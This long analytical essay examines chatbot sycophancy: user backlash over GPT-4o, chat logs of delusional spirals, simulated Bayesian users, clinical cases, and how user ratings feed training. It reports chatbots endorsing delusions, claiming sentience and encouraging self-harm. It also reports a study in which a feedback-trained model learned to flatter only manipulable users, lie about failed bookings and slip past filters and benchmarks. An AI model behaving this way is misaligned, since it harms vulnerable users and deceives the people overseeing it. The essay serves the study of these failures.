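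Larger collections of posts suggest that the protest was about more than attachment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share concerned OpenAI's conduct and trustworthiness, and almost 10% concerned users' rights and how society should govern AI. A user who wasn't emotionally reliant on GPT-4o could still be angry that OpenAI withdrew a product they paid for.

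Posts are a poor guide to users who don't post, though. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collected every public English post on X with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, at the height of the first protest, and found 1,482. If the 0.1% referred to even 500 million daily users, it would be 500,000 people, most of whom probably never posted. A post also can't show whether its writer was lonely before using GPT-4o, became lonely while using it, or was never lonely. The case shows that some people will choose an older and more flattering model when they can, but not that flattery made them dependent or that they were unusually vulnerable.

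### A trial that could settle it

A developer could answer the question with the kind of A/B test it already runs. It would first measure how vulnerable and validation-seeking people were, using a survey or their earlier conversations. It would then randomly assign each person one of two versions of the same model, equally capable and warm, but with one agreeing with users more readily. It would not pay them to take part. After six months, the developer would count how many people assigned to each version were still using it, separately for vulnerable users and everyone else.

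The next table uses invented numbers, with 5% of users vulnerable at the start. The last two columns show the flattering version's results under each explanation.

| | Candid version | If flattery holds vulnerable users | If flattery drives others away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users still active | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Other users still active | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| Vulnerable share of those left | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

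The vulnerable share of the remaining users is the same under both explanations, so the first two rows could distinguish them but a survey of current users couldn't. The developer should run the same comparison for validation-seeking users, because they only partly overlap with vulnerable users. It should also ask people about their sleep, work and time with others, because someone can use a chatbot for longer without being worse off.

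The test would need about 6,000 vulnerable users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 82% retention. If 5% of users are vulnerable, that requires about 240,000 people in total. If the group of interest is as rare as the 0.15% of users whom OpenAI counted as attached, it requires about 8 million. A university couldn't run a trial that large, but 8 million was only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025.

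No developer appears to have published a test of whether flattery keeps these users longer. OpenAI's test of HH probably came closest, but the company has not published the return rates. Its trial with MIT did not vary flattery.

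## Whether chatbots make deluded users or find them

A flattering chatbot might not only keep users but also persuade them of something false. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief. The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis", though this isn't a diagnosis. If chatbots make ordinary users deluded, the number of users who want confirmation can grow even if no new users join.

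### The cases in the press

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases. It also reports that the press had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and that AI companies faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

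Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but kept using it.

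Reporters mostly learn of deluded users from the users themselves, their relatives, their lawyers or a support group. Someone who recovers quietly, or whose family takes the episode for an ordinary relapse, is unlikely to be counted. Grandiose beliefs are probably over-represented too, because people who think they have made a great discovery want to tell someone.

The counts also lack a comparison. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots were harmless. A list of 50 or 300 people can't show whether the true number is higher than that. The transcripts can, however, show that chatbots sometimes encourage dangerous beliefs once a user has them.

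### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of such transcripts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and asked them to share their logs. The Human Line Project supplied other logs, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, that their software couldn't read, or that showed no sign of delusion.

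That left 19 users, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Three users account for 57% of the messages. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Several started using the chatbot for ordinary things, such as career advice, a screenplay or ideas for inventions, so there is little sign that the prospect of flattery attracted them.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and wrote 28 yes-or-no labels for messages. The labels cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusions, mental health and the risk of harm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each label that applied to its sender. The team counted a label as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some labels. To check the results, three people judged each of 560 messages without seeing the model's scores.

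| Code | Share of messages | Flagged messages in the check that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
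| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

If the confirmation rate of 4 in 13 held for all the messages flagged as giving the user grand significance, the true share would be nearer 12% than 37.5%, though 13 messages are far too few to be sure. Among the randomly drawn messages in the check, Gemini applied the codes about twice as often as the human majority did. People confirmed its labels for claims of sentience much more often than its labels for grand significance.

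Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages that are sycophantic at more than 70% in their main chart but more than 80% in their introduction. Both figures count restating what someone said as sycophancy, though good listeners do that too. The paper also has no comparison with ordinary users. Chatbots might often praise people who are discussing holiday plans, and Moore and colleagues say that their codes don't identify delusional conversations. Of the messages for which the logs recorded the model, 81% were with GPT-4o, but that was also ChatGPT's default model for much of the period.

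Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) wrongly describes the material as transcripts of 19 conversations. It came from thousands of conversations with 19 people. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged users who expressed a wish to harm others, which they did in 82 messages. The introduction and a chart give the share as a third, while the main text gives 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since the chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

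Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Only three people sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and two sent five or more of the violent ones. The percentages therefore describe how a chatbot treated a few people, though such failures are serious even when they affect few people.

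### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages came before long stretches of further conversation, which bears on whether flattery keeps people talking. For each code they fitted

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁·(code present) + β₂·(fraction of conversation completed)

After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, and it was also longer after messages that attributed grand significance to the user.

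The equation has no term for the individual user, though one of the 19 typically had conversations of 6 messages and another of 196. If the people who fell in love with a chatbot also talked to it at length about everything else, romantic messages would appear to prolong conversations even if they had no effect. Long conversations may also give romance time to develop. The result offers some evidence about what keeps these users talking, but it can't show that the chatbot's romantic declarations made anyone stay, and it doesn't measure whether users came back.

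### Who leads whom

A related paper used almost the same logs to ask whether the user or the chatbot was driving the delusions. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. In their statistical model, each delusional message pushes later messages towards delusion, and the push fades with every turn. For a user's message, the model is roughly

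log-odds of delusion = baseline + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂

where z₁ is what remains of the pushes from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ is what remains from the user's own. The chatbot's messages have an equation of the same kind. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Influence | Strength before fading | Turns until half has faded | Average push in the logs |
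|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong, brief effect on the chatbot, which had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would be delusional. A chatbot generates each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing so. Reducing its tendency to agree with users might therefore help less in conversations where it has already endorsed a delusion than in new ones.

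The model fit much worse without the chatbot's influence on users, which Mehta and colleagues take as evidence that users and chatbots reinforced each other. They acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove cause. A user who has not slept for three days may send many delusional messages and receive many delusional replies that night, so each reply would predict the next message even if the replies had no effect on the user. The software that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, which could make neighbouring labels agree more than they should. And since every log came from someone who had spiralled, the analysis can't show why these people spiralled when others didn't.

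Even so, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, while users did so in 15.3% of theirs. Chatbot messages may be longer and so more likely to contain a delusional sentence, but the difference is hard to explain if the chatbots only echoed their users.

### How a rational user could spiral

Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, so Chandra and colleagues simulated the process. Their simulated user reasons perfectly, as in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, but here what the user says also depends on what they have come to believe.

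Suppose the question is whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. The user starts undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to their belief in it. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
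3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it picks whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks honestly.

A fact that supports the falsehood is 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A user who starts 50% sure of the falsehood becomes 60% sure after one such fact and 77% sure after three. If the user sees 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it, the odds are multiplied by about 130, which makes the user 99.2% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100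 rounds.

The user's changing opinion drives the spiral. If p is the user's belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next fact supports it is

π·p + (1 − π)·0.4

With an honest chatbot, π is zero and the chance that a piece of evidence supports the falsehood is always 40%, so the user drifts towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement that puts π between 50% and 70% for leading models. At 60%, the chance is 46% for an undecided user, 52% for one who is 60% sure of the falsehood and 70% for one who is 90% sure. Once a user is more than about 57% sure, more of the evidence supports the falsehood than the truth, and a single misleading fact at the start is enough to take an undecided user past that point.

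In 10,000 simulated conversations at each rate of flattery, catastrophic spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot flattered 10% of the time, and half of the simulated users spiralled when it always flattered. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the flattering one at every rate.

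Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth only partly solves the problem, because it can still choose which true facts to present. When the user states the falsehood, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random.

### Why a warning helps only partly

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. This user is still at risk, because some of the chatbot's agreement is honest and so still counts as evidence. Suppose the user knows that π is 60% and says that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot would agree 84% of the time if the user were right and 76% of the time if the user were wrong, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 0.84/0.76, or about 1.1. An undecided user would need 46 agreements in a row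 to become 99% sure. Disagreement keeps its full weight, because only an honest reply can disagree.

The simulated user has a harder task because they must estimate π from the conversation. A mildly sycophantic chatbot is hard to tell from an honest one for a long time, and a user who underestimates its sycophancy trusts its agreement too much. Spirals were therefore still more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%. They declined from 60% upwards because heavy flattery is easy to spot. A chatbot that selectively presented true facts was more dangerous to warned users than one that made facts up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

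The remaining risk is small in this model. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that an undecided user who understands the chatbot correctly can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The unwarned user calculates ideally but spirals so often because they wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Real people may be worse off than either user, since Torres and Brooks both suspected flattery and kept going.

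The user's starting belief also matters a great deal. Someone who gives an idea a one-in-a-thousand chance voices it once in a thousand rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot mostly confirms their disbelief. The model better explains how a chatbot could strengthen a suspicion than how it could create an absurd belief in someone who had never considered it. But in the chat logs, chatbots also made grand claims unprompted, which the simulated ones never do.

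### The amplification spiral

The psychiatrists Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose a broader explanation in their literature review, *Characterizing the spiral*. They suggest that sycophancy combines with linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot adopts the user's vocabulary and style, and hyperpersonalised generation, in which it builds on the user's history and ideas. They call the combination an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one.

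Of the two additions, mirroring has the better evidence. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted to the user's style mainly in its first reply, while users gradually moved towards the chatbot's. The evidence for personalisation comes more from individual cases. One man asked ChatGPT to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. When his mother was angry that he had switched off a shared printer, the chatbot reportedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". The chatbot supplied new material for his suspicion as well as confirming it.

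Augustin told the Wall Street Journal, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, that mirroring and personalisation "give the experience of talking not to a system, but to someone". If he is right, a chatbot could become much less flattering and still draw people into delusional spirals. But the review presents the framework as a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have varied the three features separately to see which matters.

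### What clinicians have seen

Clinical evidence on AI psychosis is limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on written scenarios. Most published cases involve people with some other cause for psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania doctors attributed to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

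In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had already been diagnosed and had taken antipsychotic medication for six weeks, with little improvement, before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his psychosis, but it could have made recovery harder.

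Pierre and colleagues published a more troubling case of new psychosis in 2025. According to Augustin and colleagues, the patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotics, which alone can cause a relapse.

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of a large Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". Fortune (2026) reported that they screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, in the records of 126 patients. The researchers judged that 38 of these 126 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions, which affected 11.

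Those 11 are about 0.02% of the patients screened. The true number is almost certainly higher, because a case counts only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the cases as the tip of the iceberg and reports a clear increase over time in notes about possible harm. That increase could come from more patients using chatbots or more clinicians asking about them, even if each user's risk stayed constant. Because everyone in the records was already a psychiatric patient, the study can't show whether chatbots make mentally healthy people ill.

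### Three readings of the same cases

People may simply be bringing existing delusions to chatbots. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts how people with psychosis have built new technology into their beliefs for more than a century. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) places chatbots in this pattern, and the 19-year-old's case fits it well. But chatbots, unlike radios, respond to what people tell them, and the Stanford logs show them elaborating on delusions in conversation. Chatbots probably shape at least the content of some delusions, even where they didn't cause the illness.

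More evidence supports the view that chatbots worsen delusions in people prone to them. It includes the Danish notes, the case of the man with drug-induced mania, and the persistence of delusional exchanges in the logs. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this, in which a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. None of this evidence includes a comparison with similar people who didn't use chatbots, so worsening is plausible but unmeasured. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the reported cases can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

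The claim that chatbots cause delusions in well people depends mostly on individual cases like Torres's. "No history of mental illness" usually means no diagnosis, and many people prone to delusional thinking are never diagnosed. Torres was also taking ketamine, which can distort perception by itself. In the Stanford logs, 15 of the 19 users had at least five messages that Gemini marked as mentioning their own mental health condition. That includes self-diagnosed and past conditions, and some of the marks are bound to be wrong in logs this long. Still, the count is a reason not to assume that these users were well beforehand. Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can start the decline but "does not make the biological conditions" for delusions.

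### The missing incidence data

To choose between these readings, researchers would need to know how often new delusions arise in people who use chatbots and in similar people who don't. The table shows what each reading predicts as chatbot use spreads.

| | Chatbots cause delusions in well people | Chatbots worsen delusions in prone people | Existing delusions move to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
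| New psychosis in people with no earlier signs | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New psychosis in people with earlier signs | May rise | Rises | Unchanged |
| Relapses among existing patients | May rise | Rises | Unchanged |
| Share of delusions that involve a chatbot | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Press counts and the Danish notes do little to show which of the three readings is right, because they mostly cover the bottom row, where the readings don't differ. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users with possible psychosis or mania doesn't help either, because it covers only people who were already using ChatGPT.

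Ordinary health registers could detect a large effect fairly quickly. At 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a region of a million adults would have about 250, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by 16. If half the adults used chatbots and this doubled their risk, the region would see about 125 extra cases, far more than chance would usually produce. If it raised their risk by a tenth, there would be only 12 or 13, too few to distinguish from normal variation. A country of 50 million adults would see about 625 extra cases from the smaller effect, well beyond chance, though changes in drug use or diagnosis could produce a rise of that size.

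Total case numbers still couldn't show whether the people who became ill had been well or already prone to delusions. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's tendency to delusional thinking before they became heavy chatbot users, then follow them for years. A long follow-up would also show whether chatbots only bring forward illnesses that would have come anyway. If so, the rate of new psychosis would rise as chatbot use spread and later fall back, perhaps below its old level for a while, because some of the people who would have become ill in those years would already have done so.

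## Whether these users' ratings reach training

The people chatbots mislead can make the next model more flattering only if they give feedback and developers use it in retraining.

### Routes from a user to the next model

OpenAI has trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and reportedly on their choices between side-by-side answers. It has also used A/B tests to choose which versions to release. Meta has trained on the heart emojis people leave on answers from its assistant, Meta AI.

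Meta has also described choosing releases by predicting users' reactions before anyone has used the new version, which takes fewer resources than A/B tests. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to estimate how likely an answer is to receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. The researchers suggest using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

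Usage goals are a less direct route. Whether someone returns next week depends on much more than one answer, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from answers. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* summarises the New York Times investigation as finding that OpenAI optimised GPT-4o for maximum engagement. That goes further than the employees' account, in which daily return rates helped one version win.

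Conversations can affect training even if nobody rates them. Meta took the prompts for its heart training from real use of the chatbot, so if more lonely people began using it, more of the prompts would come from them.

Anthropic's researchers discuss what might happen if a company trains preference models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they don't say whether Anthropic does. Anthropic's training to reduce flattery in relationship advice used Claude's judgments instead.

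### Hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of training a chatbot on its users' reactions. People give hearts to about 0.1% of Meta AI's answers. The hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and what the researchers call "AI bonding", and often come at the end of a conversation.

The team first found that, among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But ten points is 100 times the usual heart rate of 0.1%, and people who give hearts may be those who would have come back anyway.

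The researchers then trained the heart-predicting model on a million answers. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of answers with a heart to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate. Every positive example came from the few people who give hearts, and answers without a heart counted as negative examples.

Finally, they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

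| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Since people often give hearts when saying goodbye, the version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company trying to prolong conversations would want the opposite, so training on ratings and selecting versions that people use more can push a chatbot in different directions.

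The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128. If the link with retention were causal, the increase would raise the odds of someone coming back by about 0.02%. The 9.7% increase is barely distinguishable from chance, and the researchers' calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may have sent many.

The test still shows that a small number of users' reactions can change a public chatbot, and that the response is largest where people look for company. It doesn't show who gave the hearts, or whether the chatbot agreed more with users' opinions. Two features of the model that predicted hearts would probably favour sycophancy. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the training examples barely reduced the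 bias against refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to control it.

Cheerfulness could also lead chatbots to agree with users. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for people's wellbeing, predicts that if training rewards affirmation, models will come to equate supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs. The third view's evidence linking warmth to errors makes this plausible, but Meta's test didn't measure it.

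### How 2% of users can matter

The first view's simple model leaves out the possibility that a chatbot learns to flatter some people and be candid with others. In late 2024, before the trouble with GPT-4o, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) tested whether training on user ratings would teach a model to do this.

They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, in a repeated cycle:

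1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of situations in which someone consults a chatbot, such as a person tempted to return to drugs who talks to a therapy chatbot.
2. The model being trained answered.
3. Another language model played the user and rated the answer.
4. The researchers trained the model on the answers with especially good and especially bad ratings, then started again with the new version.

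Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where nobody has compared two answers to the same question.

At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful answers. Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

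In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could get good ratings from them through harmful behavior. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It learned this even when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, so some other difference between the groups was enough for it to treat them differently.

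Some invented numbers help to explain why so few users can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer gets a thumbs-up from 90% of gameable users and 20% of others, while a candid answer gets one from 30% and 80%. If 2% of users are gameable, the average approval rates are:

- candid with everyone: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 80% = 79.0%
- flattering with everyone: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4%
- flattering with gameable users only: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 80% = 80.2%

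A model that has to treat everyone the same way should score best by being candid. If it can tell the groups apart, it scores best by flattering the 2%, and the majority's ratings don't discourage this. Overall approval rises by only 1.2 points, which a developer could easily mistake for a small general improvement.

The model must identify these users quite accurately, though. With these numbers, flattery increases the model's reward only if at least half of the people who receive it are gameable. If the model recognises 90% of gameable users, it can misidentify at most about 1.8% of other users as gameable. That is easy when the profiles are designed to differ. The signs are fainter in real conversations, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much more information.

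Williams and colleagues point out that it is harder for a model to learn to target particular people when paid raters score its answers. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can only learn what raters in general reward. When users rate the answers themselves, the model may be able to tell from a user's messages what kind of answer that person will reward.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were language models instructed to play people who reward harmful answers. The experiment shows how such ratings affect a model in training, but not how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues consider it plausible that at least a small minority do. The therapy conversations were also single exchanges, whereas the delusional spirals in people's chat logs developed over hundreds of messages. The choice of model seems to matter less, because Gemma 2 models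 with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

### Filters, safety data and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed in public datasets that reward safe answers. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected answers as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about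 failed bookings. It instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Standard tests mostly missed the harmful behaviour. Even when every simulated user was gameable, scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour, so a developer could be falsely reassured.

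Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What people rate highly on Claude

Simulated users can't show whether real people reward answers that might harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in Claude's conversations. They studied disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make judgments that aren't really their own or act against their own values.

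They sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as ordinary coding, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The grades usually reflect what could happen to the user, because a transcript rarely shows what did. The model also graded circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as vulnerability. The paper and The Decoder's article give these rates for severe cases:

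| What the conversation showed | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted reality, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Distorted value judgments, such as the user leaving moral questions to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted action, such as the user handing over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
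| Reliance on the chatbot for daily functioning | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the chatbot as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Chatbots most often risked distorting people's view of reality by flattering their existing beliefs, and users mostly asked for that confirmation and built on it.

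These rates are uncertain. One person labelled 50 conversations to check the model's grades. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one, and severe cases are so rare that a few such errors could change their estimated rate a lot.

The researchers also used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Sharma and colleagues say this pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect a difference between personal chats and coding, but they don't give the size of the gap in the text.

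Timing could explain some of the gap. Flagged conversations became more common between October 2024 and November 2025, while the thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. That rate averaged about 77.3% in the first seven months and 82.7% after that. If flagged conversations were three times as common in the later period, 81.2% of them would have a thumbs-up even if users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same period. The researchers describe checking for differences between subjects, but not between months.

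Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, those in which someone regretted a judgment or action that Claude had influenced received far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later told it things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average.

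Regretted actions got lower ratings partly because the classifier usually counted an action as distorted only if the user showed regret. Someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude would not be counted, and their thumbs-up would remain in the data. The figure for value judgments is also doubtful, because the researchers found no such case in the December sample and no clear example while developing the classifier.

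The result for false beliefs is the most worrying for the feedback loop. A person who thinks Claude has exposed a conspiracy is likely to be grateful, so a developer who trains on their rating will reward the answer that misled them.

### Who gives the ratings

In the rated conversations, all three kinds of potential distortion became more common over the period, especially from about June 2025. Signs of vulnerability also became more common, and by November about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability.

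Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the rise. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The people giving feedback may also have changed, because better models make fewer obvious mistakes and so receive fewer complaints about them. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 ratings come from conversations with vulnerable users and 500 come from programmers. If programmers then give half as many ratings, the vulnerable share rises from 4% to 5.3%, even though vulnerable users behave as before. The steady rise in the thumbs-up rate fits this explanation. But the rates of potential distortion also rose within high-risk subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't fully explain the increase.

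The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It was gradual, so the researchers doubt that the new models alone caused it. They suggest that new models may contribute to "feedback loops" by changing who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave. This is close to the first view, but they offer it only as a possibility.

The paper also allows a rough check of the guess in the first view that validation-seeking users give five times as much feedback as others. About 31,000 conversations in the December sample, or 2.1%, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. If about 4% of rated conversations did, vulnerability was about twice as common in them as in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues advise against comparing rates between the two collections because people choose which conversations to rate. The comparison here is meant to measure that choice, but the collections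 also cover different months and count conversations, not people, and vulnerable users aren't necessarily looking for validation. Still, a small group that gave feedback at twice the usual rate would be far outnumbered in the ratings by everyone else.

Another of the paper's results is much weaker evidence that harmful conversations attract people. In months when a larger share of rated conversations were about mental health, a larger share of those mental health conversations also showed potential for disempowerment (a correlation of 0.92). But both shares were rising over the same 14 months, which alone could produce a strong correlation. The researchers also warn that they can't separate changes in taste from changes in who was giving feedback.

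### From ratings to a preference model

A company's other training signals may correct for users' taste for flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested this for one such signal, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a bad answer, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model scored them for best-of-N selection, as in Shapira and colleagues' test. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

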